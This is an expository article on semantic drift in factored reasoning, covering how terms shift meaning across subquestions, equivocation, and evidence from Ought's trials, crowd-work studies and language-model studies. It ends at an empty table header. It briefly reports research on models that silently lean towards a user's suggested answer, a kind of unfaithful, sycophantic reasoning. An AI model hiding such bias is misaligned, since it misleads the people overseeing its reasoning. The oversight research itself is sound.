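# How terms change meaning between a question and its subquestions in factored reasoning

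## How a word changes meaning when a question is divided

In factored reasoning, a person or a model splits a large question, the *parent question*, into smaller *subquestions*. Each subquestion goes to a separate worker, either a person or a single run of a language model, who sees little else. A last step, *recomposition*, combines the workers' subanswers into an answer to the parent question. Ought, a non-profit research organisation that did much of the early work on the method, called it factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the contributions as "small and mostly context-free" and the contributors as people who don't know the big picture.

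Words take part of their meaning from the text around them, and dividing a question removes that text. A worker can read a term in a different sense from the one it has in the parent question, and return an answer that is correct in that sense but doesn't fit the parent question. In this setting, *semantic drift* is a difference between a term's meaning in the parent question and the meaning a subanswer relies on. The phrase also refers to the historical change of word meanings in a language, and *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the gradual loss of relevance, coherence or truth in a long generated text.

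### Dividing, answering, recombining

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used a language model for the whole process. One of their questions is whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. An obvious way to divide it is to ask separately how many members each band had. The model first writes a list of subquestions, then answers each one in a fresh context, where it cannot see the parent question or the other subquestions. Some subquestions contain a placeholder for the answer to another, so the model returns to its list, fills in the answers it has, and sends out the next batch. When it signals that it has enough answers, it gets the parent question again with all the subquestions and subanswers, and gives a final answer.

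*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods that use more computation on each answer, distinguishes systems in which human designers fix the subtasks in advance from those in which a model helps choose them. Fixed subtasks suit work with a known order, such as designing, coding, reviewing and testing a program.

Ought's case for the method begins with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. You could then answer many questions that you couldn't answer alone. If each copy also had 100 assistants, the next level would add 10,000 workers, and further levels could be added in the same way. Ought wanted to know what such a tree could and couldn't do.

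The practical motive for dividing questions was oversight. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, used the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert answers no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another answers yes, because over ten years the surgery pays for itself. A layperson cannot tell which answer is better, but can open a recent clinical trial and check which of two answers correctly lists the factors it mentions. If the large answer rests on enough small ones like this, someone who could never check it whole can check it in pieces. Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer* (2022) likewise argues that once the steps of a language model's reasoning are explicit, people can supervise the steps and not only the result.

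Workers get little context partly because the method is meant for questions too big for any one of them, and partly because a worker who knows the parent question may lean towards the answer that somebody seems to want, without saying so. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this by adding misleading cues to their questions, such as a user's suggested answer. Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the model reasoned step by step in one context, but by only 3.6 points under factored decomposition. On ordinary questions, however, factored decomposition scored 81.8%, against 86.0% for step-by-step reasoning. That gap includes all the accuracy lost through isolation, so it doesn't show how much was lost to misread words alone.

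### What the worker does not see

A fresh context removes biasing text, but it also removes definitions, which may be in the same paragraph. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes an example from a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the contract's definition, the distributor does not have to report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list. A language model got this wrong when it was given the clause without the definition, and answered correctly once it had the definition.

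The *local meaning* of a term is the one that the parent question or its source document gives it. The *usual meaning* is the one a reader assumes when no local meaning is given. The reporting clause doesn't show that the two differ because, as Wu and Xiao explain, its drafter wrote it for readers who already knew the definitions. Similarly, someone who divides a question has just read the parent question and its definitions, so a subquestion that looks complete to them may be incomplete to anyone else. This problem can affect people as well as models. In a trial by Ought (2020), judges who saw only short quotations from a film review had to decide whether "kids" and "brats" meant high-school students, when other parts of the review suggested immature adults.

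### Five primes up to ten

Contracts and film reviews leave some room for argument about who misread what. An arithmetical example, which comes from debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, leaves none. A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. There are four primes up to 10, namely 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose someone claims that there are five, and splits the claim into two parts:

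- there are 3 primes between 0 and 5;
- there are 2 primes between 5 and 10.

One worker checks the first part, finds 2, 3 and 5, and approves a count of three. Another checks the second part, finds 5 and 7, and approves a count of two. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic, but the total of five is wrong because the number 5 appears in both parts and is counted twice.

The trouble is in "between", which may or may not include the numbers at either end. There are four ways to settle it, if the word has to mean the same thing in both parts:

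| Reading of "between" | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | Sum | What becomes of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends excluded | 2, 3 | 7 | 3 | Both counts are false, and the sum omits 5 |
| Only the upper end included | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | 4 | "2 primes between 5 and 10" is false |
| Only the lower end included | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | 4 | "3 primes between 0 and 5" is false |
| Both ends included | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 5 | Both counts are true, but the sum counts 5 twice |

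No single reading makes both counts true and also allows them to be added. Only the last reading makes both counts true, but the ranges then overlap, so the overlap must be subtracted from the sum, giving 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. Under the two middle readings, the number 5 falls in exactly one range, so adding the counts gives the right total, but one of the counts is false.

The question "How many primes are there between 0 and 10?" has the answer four whether or not "between" includes the endpoints, because neither 0 nor 10 is prime. Splitting the range at 4 would also have been safe, because 4 is not prime. But the range was split at 5, which is prime, so the answer came to depend on what "between" means. Finding nothing unclear in a close reading of the parent question therefore doesn't show that its subquestions will be clear.

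### The form of the error

The argument uses a claim X, which has two senses, to support a conclusion Y. In the first sense, X1, the claim is true but does not imply Y. In the second sense, X2, it implies Y but is false. Whoever checks whether X is true reads it as X1, whoever checks whether X implies Y reads it as X2, and both approve.

In the primes example, X is the pair of counts and Y is the claim that there are five primes up to 10. In X1, "between" includes both ends, while in X2 each number belongs to only one range. In the debate experiments, a dishonest debater could switch between two such senses on purpose, defending whichever one was not under attack. In factored reasoning, the same switch can happen when two honest workers never see each other's steps.

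Logicians have long called this pattern *equivocation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines it as an argument that exploits the ambiguity of a term used at least twice, with one meaning the first time and another the second. It gives an old example: death is the end of life, and the end of life is happiness, so to die is to be happy. "End" means stopping in the first premise and purpose in the second.

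The philosopher Tom Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, argues that the fault in an equivocal argument lies in the arguer's reasons and not in the logic. One of his examples is that bats are mammals and bats have handles, so some mammals have handles. This argument is valid if "bats" means the same thing throughout, but no single meaning gives the arguer a reason to believe both premises. The fault is much harder to see in another of his examples, in which equality between people is impossible because individuals differ, socialism presupposes equality, and socialism is therefore mistaken. This argument may equivocate between equal outcomes and equal treatment. Stoneham holds that the word alone cannot show whether it does, so one has to ask what reasons the arguer has for each premise and which kind of equality those reasons support.

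This account fits factored reasoning closely, because the person recomposing the answers has no reasons for the premises beyond what the workers sent back. That person cannot detect an overlap from the counts 3 and 2 alone, but can if the workers return their lists, since the number 5 appears in both. Stoneham also observes that two people can use a name successfully only if both in fact mean the same person. If one has met a John Doe at parties and the other has read books by a John Doe, agreeing to use the name for one man does not make the guest and the author the same man. Likewise, telling two workers to use a word in the same way does not ensure that they will if neither knows how the other is using it.

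Drift is a change in a term's meaning between the parent question and one subanswer. It leads to equivocation only when the combined argument depends on the term keeping its meaning. A worker can therefore drift without harm, as the cut at 4 shows.

### Drift and ordinary mistakes

Workers also make ordinary mistakes. Suppose the worker on the second range excludes 5 but believes 9 is prime, and so lists 7 and 9. The count is 2, the same as the count from the worker who read "between" as inclusive. This list is wrong under any reading of "between" because 9 is not prime, whereas the other worker's list is correct under the inclusive reading. A useful test is whether some reasonable reading of the question makes the subanswer true. If one does, but the parent question needs a different reading, the error is drift.

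Wu and Xiao draw a similar distinction based on the standard an answer fails to meet. A factual error conflicts with knowledge about the world. An answer that is wrong because the worker lacked a local definition may be consistent with everything the worker knows or was shown, and the error can be found only by checking the full source document. Looking up the facts again will therefore not help. A checker who takes the Guster subquestion, counts the band's touring musicians and gets the same number as the first worker has confirmed the count but still does not know whether the parent question meant touring musicians.

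Missing information can also cause errors that are not drift. Wu and Xiao separate three cases: the term's usual meaning conflicts with its local one, the general idea is right but its boundary in this document is unknown, or the worker needs some other fact or rule from outside the definition. Only the first two involve a term that changed its meaning. Wu and Xiao did not sort their own questions this way, so their error rates cannot be broken down by case.

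### Shared misreading and divergent readings

The wrong total of five can come about in two ways. Both workers may include both ends of their ranges, which is wrong here because the counts can be added only if the ranges don't overlap. This is a *shared misreading*, in which all workers give a term the same wrong meaning. Or the first worker may include only the upper end and get 2, 3 and 5, while the second includes only the lower end and gets 5 and 7. These are *divergent readings*, in which different workers give the same term different meanings. The lists are identical in both cases. Asking each worker to define "between" would immediately reveal divergent readings, but would reveal a shared misreading only to someone who compared the common definition with what the addition requires.

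Shared misreading is a particular worry when the workers are copies of one language model, since they bring the same habits to every subquestion. Wu and Xiao wrote questions around invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and withheld the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong at first, and on 93 of those, ten further attempts all gave the same wrong answer. Changing to another model gave limited help. Among the questions both models answered, DeepSeek missed 78% of those that GPT-6-astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. These figures count wrong answers rather than misreadings, and some of the questions are about words in their usual meaning, so part of the overlap may come from questions that are simply hard.

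In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) imagine one AI agent that sets policy and instructs another to flag "high-risk" cases. The first agent means any case that raises a concern, but the second flags only severe ones and lets the rest through, while both act as if they were enforcing the same policy. Schoenegger and colleagues call it contradictory divergence when one agent accepts a term for an event and the other rejects it, and contrary divergence when one accepts or rejects the term and the other stays neutral. Both measure disagreement between agents, so two agents that misread "high-risk" in the same way would score zero on each.

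## Finding the words that depend on the original question

The time to look for words that depend on the original question is before it is split, while each word still appears with its definition, because workers often don't notice later that a definition is missing. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) gave three language models financial figures with labels that didn't specify exactly what the figures measured. Only one of the 162 answers included a question to the user. Of five further models, GPT-6.1 Sol did much better and mostly asked about the gap or pointed it out, but each of the other four got at least 99 of 126 answers wrong. A model's confidence is little help in detecting the problem either. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), models that settle on one reading of an ambiguous question tend to show less uncertainty than they do on questions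 they get wrong.

### Marking the question

Whoever divides the question can work through it as follows:

1. Read the parent question with every definition, heading and note that comes with it, and mark each expression that could mean something else in another document.
2. Beside each mark, write the meaning that the parent question gives the expression, and where it does so. If it gives none, choose a meaning now or ask the person who posed the question.
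3. Add whatever the parent question assumes without saying, such as the year, the country or the group of people.
4. Draft the subquestions and mark those too, because dividing a question can bring in new trouble, as it did with "between" in the primes example.
5. Test whether another reading of each marked expression would change the parent answer, and keep the marks on those where it would.

A short question can need several marks. The title of Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, is a real question from a widely used test set. It leaves open which championship, what counts as rich, and when. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, while the test set's answer was Manchester City.

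Familiar words need marking as well as technical or unusual ones. Wu and Xiao found that familiar words with special definitions caused more errors than invented words did. They also checked how well a term's frequency or rarity picked out the questions that models got wrong, and neither scored above 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model can make a first pass through the question, but someone should check its work. Huang and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on telling underspecified questions from fully specified ones, and the best agreed with expert labels on 77% of 150 questions.

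### What to look for

Common words with a special definition are the easiest to miss. One contract that Wu and Xiao used defines "Term" as the period from the signing date to the end date. A reader can at least guess from the capital letter that the word is defined somewhere. Players in many online games use "tank" for the player who takes hits to protect the group, and nothing about the word itself shows that it has a special meaning.

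Many variables and symbols have a customary meaning that a worker can fall back on when a subquestion doesn't define them. Suppose a parent question uses *n* for the number of patients who finished a trial. A worker who gets only "Is *n* above 200?" and the trial report may use the number who enrolled, since researchers often write *n* for the size of a sample. Column headings and field names cause the same problem. In one of the tests by Yadav and colleagues, a field called "growth" held a month's change in the total assets of a category of funds. GPT-4.1 reported this figure as the net inflow, the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The real net inflow was about a third as large, because the change in assets also includes market movements.

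A pronoun such as "it" usually shows that something is missing, but a description such as "the iceberg" may not. If the parent question concerns an iceberg that a supply ship struck last year, a worker who sees only "How tall was the iceberg?" may answer for the one that sank the *Titanic*. Some nouns also need completing, even though no pronoun marks the gap. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked people to rewrite Wikipedia sentences so that they would make sense alone. One sentence, about Croatia's football team, described reaching the 2018 final as "their best result thus far". It needed the team's name in place of "their" and the words "in the FIFA World Cup", because a best result has to be a result in something. Only about 30% of the sentences already made sense alone.

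Boundary and threshold words include "between" and "high-risk", and ordinary phrases such as "over 65" and "within 30 days". One extra sentence is usually enough to clarify whether an endpoint counts. A threshold is harder to specify if nobody has chosen a number.

In the last kind, the time, place or population is unstated, so there is no word to mark. "What share of women work part time?" could mean a share of all women or of women with jobs. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* describes a lead model that gave its helpers vague instructions, so one looked into the semiconductor shortage of 2021 while two others searched for supply chains in 2025. Choi and colleagues left time, place and culture out of their task, so their annotators kept "thus far" unchanged. Keeping it is reasonable when the new reader shares the writer's situation, but a language model's knowledge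 may stop years earlier. In tests by Yadav and colleagues, GPT-4.1 applied an Indian tax rule that a 2024 budget had replaced, because its training data ended before that budget.

Checklists for a particular field can go further. Yadav and colleagues' checklist for financial questions has fourteen entries, including units, dates, fees, the basis for comparison and the investor's tax status. They compiled it from regulations and practice, not from a count of what real users leave out.

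### Words as free variables

Logic and programming offer a simple model of all these cases. In "Is *x* greater than 10?", *x* is a *free variable* because the question doesn't specify what it stands for. The question has no definite answer until *x* gets a value from an *environment*, a list that gives each variable a value. The answer is yes if *x* is 12 and no if *x* is 7. By contrast, "Is there a whole number *x* whose square is 9?" needs no environment because the question specifies which values to try.

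Let A(*q*, *E*) be the answer to a subquestion *q* in an environment *E*. The parent question's environment, *E*ₚ, contains its definitions and assumptions. The worker's environment, *E*ᵥ, contains whatever the subquestion states and the worker's own defaults for everything else. Drift occurs when the subanswer depends on a variable that has different values in *E*ₚ and *E*ᵥ. The worker correctly finds A(*q*, *E*ᵥ), but answering the parent question requires A(*q*, *E*ₚ).

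Andreev (2026), in *Semantic Chains*, uses similar notation, in which Resolve_T(*e*) = *o* means that expression *e* refers to object *o* in context T. T includes headings, dates and the roles of the people involved as well as the main text, so copying the surrounding paragraph into a subquestion may not supply the whole environment.

A computer program normally stops with an error when it reaches an undefined variable, but workers tend to answer even when a term they need is undefined. When Yadav and colleagues removed an investor's country of residence from the records, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident of India in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the country was missing. They had chosen this model because it failed in earlier trials, so the result doesn't show how often models in general make this mistake. Some newer models looked up the investor's details without being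 told to when a tool provided them, but an isolated worker may not have such a tool.

The model fits best when a question lacks one definite thing, as in Huang and colleagues' example "What's the capital?", which is complete once someone adds the country. The model also fits a defined term if the term is treated as a variable whose value is a rule for deciding what the term covers. Unlike variables in mathematics, though, a defined term such as "Trademarks" doesn't look like a variable.

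Vague terms don't fit this approach well, because the person asking may not have an exact standard in mind, in which case *E*ₚ contains no value to pass on. Huang and colleagues put "the best smartwatches" in a separate category because "best" allows many readings, perhaps infinitely many. *Speaking of Language* (2026) gives the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park without defining "vehicle", which leaves it unclear whether skateboards are banned. Whoever divides a question about the rule can decide that it covers only motor vehicles, so that all the workers have the same rule. But that decision makes the question more exact than it was, so the final answer should mention it.

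The simple model, in which workers with the same environment must read a word the same way, also fails for terms that people learn from examples. Suppose a parent question explains "serious complaint" with three cases: an injury, a data leak and a lost payment of $5,000. Two workers who receive all three cases may still disagree about whether a lost payment of $500 counts.

### Testing whether a word matters

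Marking produces a long list of words, many of them harmless. You can find the ones that matter by listing the plausible readings of each term, answering under each reading, and checking whether the parent answer changes. Yadav and colleagues use a version of this test, calling an open point "material" if changing it moves the answer by more than the rounding or tolerance allowed when reporting that answer.

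Their example is the question "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?", about an Indian mutual fund. They computed five correct answers, from 13.66% to 15.67% a year, which differ in the fees, the period and how the investor paid in or withdrew money. The choice among them clearly matters if that question stands alone. In factored reasoning, whether it matters depends on the parent question. If the parent question is whether the fund returned more than 10% a year, the choice doesn't matter, because the answer is yes under all five readings. It does matter if the threshold is 14%, because three readings give yes and two give no.

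Suppose the parent question asks whether a shop's monthly revenue per active user has risen from last year's $20, and defines an active user as someone who bought something within the last 30 days. One worker is asked for the month's revenue, which is $1.2 million, and another is asked for the number of active users. The shop has 40,000 recent buyers, so revenue per active user has risen to $30. But if the second worker doesn't see the definition and counts the 120,000 people who logged in, revenue per active user will appear to have fallen to $10.

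Computing the ratio for every possible reading is unnecessary. With revenue of $1.2 million, revenue per user is $20 at 60,000 users, so only a reading that counts more than 60,000 users can turn the rise into a fall. Counting everyone who bought within 60 days, say 57,000 people, would change the ratio, but revenue per user would still have risen.

Testing one word at a time can still miss a problem. Suppose "revenue" might also mean revenue after refunds, which is $1.1 million:

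| Reading of "active user" | Users | Before refunds | After refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought within 30 days | 40,000 | $30.00, a rise | $27.50, a rise |
| Bought within 60 days | 57,000 | $21.05, a rise | $19.30, a fall |
| Logged in within 30 days | 120,000 | $10.00, a fall | $9.17, a fall |

Changing to 60 days or subtracting refunds still gives a rise, but doing both gives a fall. With many terms there are too many combinations to try, since ten terms with two readings each give 1,024. In a simple calculation like this one, it is enough to combine all the readings that lower the answer and check whether it falls below $20.

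The $20 also needs checking. If last year's analyst divided by logins, the $20 and the $30 measure different quantities, even though both of this year's workers followed the definition.

A list of readings may also omit the one that workers use. *Not What You Meant* (2026) compared models' answers on 120 reasoning prompts with four formal readings of "not". Without instructions about which reading to use, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed the same pattern, which matched none of the four.

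### How small risks add up

Suppose, for illustration, that a parent question has 20 subquestions and each worker has a 95% chance of reading theirs correctly. If misreadings are independent, the chance that all 20 workers read correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that to 90% would require each worker to be right about 99.5% of the time. But if only five of the subquestions contain a word that could change the parent answer, only those five need to be read correctly, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

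Workers who share defaults do not make independent errors. In the extreme case, all 20 subquestions use the same term and every worker reads it the same way by default, so either everyone reads it correctly or nobody does. The chance that all 20 are right is then 95%, compared with 36% if the workers were independent. In the other 5% of cases, all 20 misread the term in the same way.

Shared defaults also make it useless to ask several workers each subquestion. Suppose the 20 subquestions depend on 20 different terms, each with two possible readings, and three workers answer each one. If their misreadings are independent, a majority reads a given term correctly 99.3% of the time, and the chance that all 20 majorities are right is 86%. If the three workers are copies with the same default, the chance stays at 36%.

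Copies of one model do often behave this way. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three models short programming tasks with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, and collected ten programs for each. On 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically in tests. On 23% to 55% of the tasks, all ten behaved identically and were wrong. Some of these failures may come from lack of skill, since all ten programs were also wrong in the same way on about a tenth of the original tasks. Others look like misreadings. One original task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number.

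Using different models may not help much either, given the overlap in errors that Wu and Xiao found. Other studies also found overlap, though they too measured wrong answers, not misread words. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and more accurate models tended to agree more. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on estimation questions. If every pair among N answers has correlation ρ, the N answers are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so at that correlation 30 answers are equivalent to about 1.65. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting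 errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range between people is 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, 30 people are equivalent to about 4.4 independent forecasters.

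## How often meanings shifted when people answered the parts

Nobody seems to have counted how often terms change meaning when people answer the parts of a divided question. Ought and several researchers who study crowdsourcing, the use of paid online workers for small tasks, ran trials in which this could have happened, but none of them made such changes a category of error. Their figures measure related things, such as wrong verdicts, unclear instructions and missing context. Survey researchers have compared answers given with and without definitions, but their respondents weren't working on parts of a larger question. The trial Ought published in January 2020 is the most informative, because each judge saw only one step of an argument and the researchers looked for the causes of each wrong verdict.

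### One step of an argument at a time

For each argument, an expert read a whole Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

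The judges had not read the review. Some saw the subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely that subclaim was. Ought called this two-level version depth 2. At depth 1, a judge saw the main claim with quotations but no subclaims. At depth 0, a judge saw only the main claim. Ought started with 51 arguments and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments on every step, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments in all.

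The verdict depended on two settings, a percentile and a threshold. The percentile reduced the percentage judgments on each step to one number. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passed if its number exceeded the threshold, and the claim counted as false if any step failed. A misread word in a single step can therefore make a true claim count as false. A false claim is accepted only if every step passes, but if just one of its steps is bad, misreading that step so that it passes is enough.

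Judges who saw the claims alone did no better than chance, and when they had to choose between true and false they got 20 of 51 right. For each depth, Ought then searched for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true:

| Depth | Fitted settings | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd percentile, threshold 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
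| 1 | 30th percentile, threshold 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 1st percentile, threshold 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 arguments. Rejecting every claim would score 51%, and depth 2 scored 18 points higher. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and three other settings at depth 2 gave 67%, 59% and 55%. The results also don't show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1.

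The fitted rule for depth 2 uses the 1st percentile of the judgments at each step. With seven or eight judgments per step, that is close to the lowest one, so a single sceptical judge could cause an argument to be rejected. The rule would therefore tend to reject arguments that judges read differently, but it would still accept a false claim that every judge misread in the same way.

Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Some may have read its words differently and others may have wanted stronger evidence, but a percentage doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Ought thought the task was not clear enough and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Arithmetic can be ambiguous too, as the primes example shows, but it is much easier to establish who misread what.

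### When "kids" means adults

One false claim, in Ought's simplified version, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotations has good reason to picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and other parts of the review suggest this, such as the mention that one activist is a college graduate.

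Ought described the general pattern with two probabilities. The false claim has a probability above 0.6 given the quotation alone, and below 0.1 given both the quotation and the full text. The odds of the claim being true fall from above 3 to 2 to below 1 to 9, so reading the rest of the review should reduce a judge's odds by a factor of more than 13.

This is close to drift, since the judge's answer is reasonable if "kids" has its usual meaning and wrong if it has the review's meaning. But the word that shifted was in the evidence, not the claim, so defining "high-school" and every other term in the claim would have made no difference. More judges would not have helped much either, because they would all have seen the same lines.

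The second expert had read the whole review but could not explain what "kids" meant, because the rules allowed experts to reply only with quotations. Judges saw at most 200 characters of quotation from a review that could be 5,000 characters long, and the clues to the activists' ages were hard to fit into one short extract. A sentence saying that the activists were adults would have been enough. Ought proposed allowing explanations in future trials but had not yet tested the change.

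### Six of the 21 wrong verdicts

To study the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. These settings wrongly accepted nine false claims and wrongly rejected twelve true ones. The researchers then listed the causes that seemed to have contributed substantially to each error:

| Error | Cause | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted (9) | Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 |
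| | The step was too complex | 8 |
| | Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| | The claim was not necessarily false | 3 |
| | Opposing quotations were poorly chosen | 2 |
| True claim rejected (12) | Evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 |
| | It was ambiguous whether the claim was true | 5 |
| | The argument lacked clear evidence | 3 |
| | A claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 |
| | Subclaims were too specific | 3 |

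Two of these causes are closest to drift. Ambiguous or figurative evidence contributed to three wrong acceptances, and an ambiguous or poorly defined claim contributed to three wrong rejections. Together they contributed to 6 of the 21 wrong verdicts, or 29%.

That is not a rate of drift, because the causes overlap. Each of the six arguments is also listed under at least two other causes, and one is listed under all five causes of wrong acceptance.

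Ambiguity is also broader than drift, because irony or an indirect hint can leave a judge unsure without any term changing its meaning. The result also depends on which rows one counts, and including every cause that mentions ambiguity raises the number of arguments from 6 to 11 of 21.

Some errors look like drift at first but involve no change in meaning. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Judges found this convincing, but the reviewer was excited to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread. The judges missed that nothing supported the link between the excitement and the politics.

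The researchers also assigned causes after they knew which verdicts were wrong, and they examined only those verdicts. The table therefore omits any misread word that didn't lead to a wrong verdict. Other settings would have produced different errors, since the fitted rule for depth 2 accepted one false claim instead of nine. Many judges also saw several steps of the same argument, so they may have had more context than an isolated worker. Ought excluded the judgments of those who reported this.

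A better count may be possible without a new experiment. Judges explained every judgment, and Ought released the explanations with the arguments. Someone could compare the 1,552 explanations from depth 2 with the original reviews and count the cases where a judge relied on a meaning that the review rules out. This count would probably be too low, because a judge who takes "kids" to mean teenagers may see no need to mention it.

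### Notes passed from one person to the next

Ought recorded less about individual words in its earlier trials. In its 2018 relay experiments, each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to the next person. Ought reported 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 problems, four of which the programmers solved. The relays differed from factored reasoning because the programmers added to one shared piece of work instead of answering separate questions.

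Restating the problem in simpler terms for the next player seemed to help. A restatement can easily lose a condition, such as whether a range includes its endpoints, but Ought did not report checking for this. Players did introduce bugs that others inherited, and they found it hard to trust strangers' work. In seven one-hour sessions that year, groups of seven to ten people also divided reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Ought drew lessons about strategy and software from these sessions but did not report how many questions were misread.

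Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) says that participants "might sometimes misinterpret the question or the text", but gives no figure for how often. Judges in that year's trials could read at most 650 characters of text. After more than two months, one question had grown to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and still had no answer. Each assignment was another chance to misread something. Ought planned to give the same subtask to several people and let them vote, which can correct one person's misreading but not a shared one.

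### Crowd workers and missing context

In *Dropping the Baton?*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) divided a task among 325 crowd workers. The task was to find the target of a fictional terrorist attack from 15 documents, ten of them relevant. The first workers chose documents, and later workers extracted facts, sorted them, ranked possible targets and wrote up the conclusion. The researchers classified errors as insufficient context, misinterpretation, inattention to background facts, failure to follow the task's goals, or low effort. A change in a term's meaning could fall under either of the first two.

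In the closest case, two relevant documents referred to terrorists by aliases, and another document revealed whose aliases they were. Workers who saw one document at a time left out the two relevant documents. An alias is like a defined term whose definition is on another page. Verroios and Bernstein describe a similar difficulty in *Context Trees*, where workers choosing the most important scenes of a novel need the whole plot to judge each scene.

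More context appeared to help. Workers who saw one document each found 7 of the 10 relevant ones, those who saw three found 9, and those who saw all 15 found all 10. But the last group had only three people, and two of them gave low-effort explanations. Together they kept 14 of the 15 documents, so they could have included the ones with aliases without working out who the aliases belonged to.

Later workers sometimes recovered a hidden meaning. Workers ranking the targets, for example, compared the information with the known facts and recognised that the "carpet" someone was to pick up was really explosives. But one worker mistook the owner of the carpet shop for a terrorist who would pick up the carpet, and four of the five final reports based on that group's work repeated the mistake. This mistake was about a person's role rather than the meaning of a word, but Li and colleagues found that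 most workers accepted earlier results as correct, so a misread term could spread in the same way.

### Instructions with planted ambiguities

In *WingIt*, Manam and Quinn (2018) put 65 ambiguities into 34 web-search tasks and gave them to 304 workers. One task asked when "the Harry Potter movie" came out, without saying which film in the series. Accuracy was 39% when workers had no way to ask about the ambiguities, and 40% to 41% when they could propose a clarification and continue without waiting for a reply. It rose to 63% to 64% when the requesters confirmed or corrected the proposal first.

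Confirming the intended meaning therefore improved results by more than 20 percentage points in these tasks. The gain doesn't show how often ordinary subquestions are ambiguous, because the researchers planted the ambiguities. Some of these were misspellings or missing output formats, which have little to do with changes in meaning.

Workers in the trial clearly read some tasks differently. When a task asked for the price of an iPhone, workers in the United States answered in dollars and workers in India in rupees. In the version without waiting, each worker's proposed clarification became part of the instructions for later workers, so a wrong guess could lead all of them to the same wrong answer. Manam and Quinn suggest that the harm from wrong guesses cancelled the benefit of correct ones, which would explain why accuracy hardly changed.

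Outside experiments, crowd workers say they often encounter unclear tasks. Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017), in *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, surveyed 100 of them. About 49% said that up to 30% of their tasks were unclear, 37% said between 31% and 60%, and 14% said more than 60%. About 27% completed more than half of the unclear tasks they encountered. In a separate exercise, workers rated the clarity of 7,100 tasks at an average of 3.77 out of 5. These figures all depend on workers noticing that something is unclear.

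## How often meanings shifted when language models answered the parts

When language models answer the subquestions, researchers can log every subquestion and subanswer and count the terms that changed meaning, which is harder to do with human judges. They have mostly counted other things, such as wrong final answers, ambiguous requests that no agent asked about, and distortion of any kind. None of the studies below gives a figure for changed terms alone.

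### One context or many

The most direct comparison is from 2023, when Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four test sets, to a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Current models are far more capable, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still useful because it used the same kind of decomposition in two ways. In one version, the model wrote and answered subquestions one at a time in a single context that included the parent question. In the other, each subquestion went to a fresh context.

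| Method | Accuracy | Points lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | Final answers changed by a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
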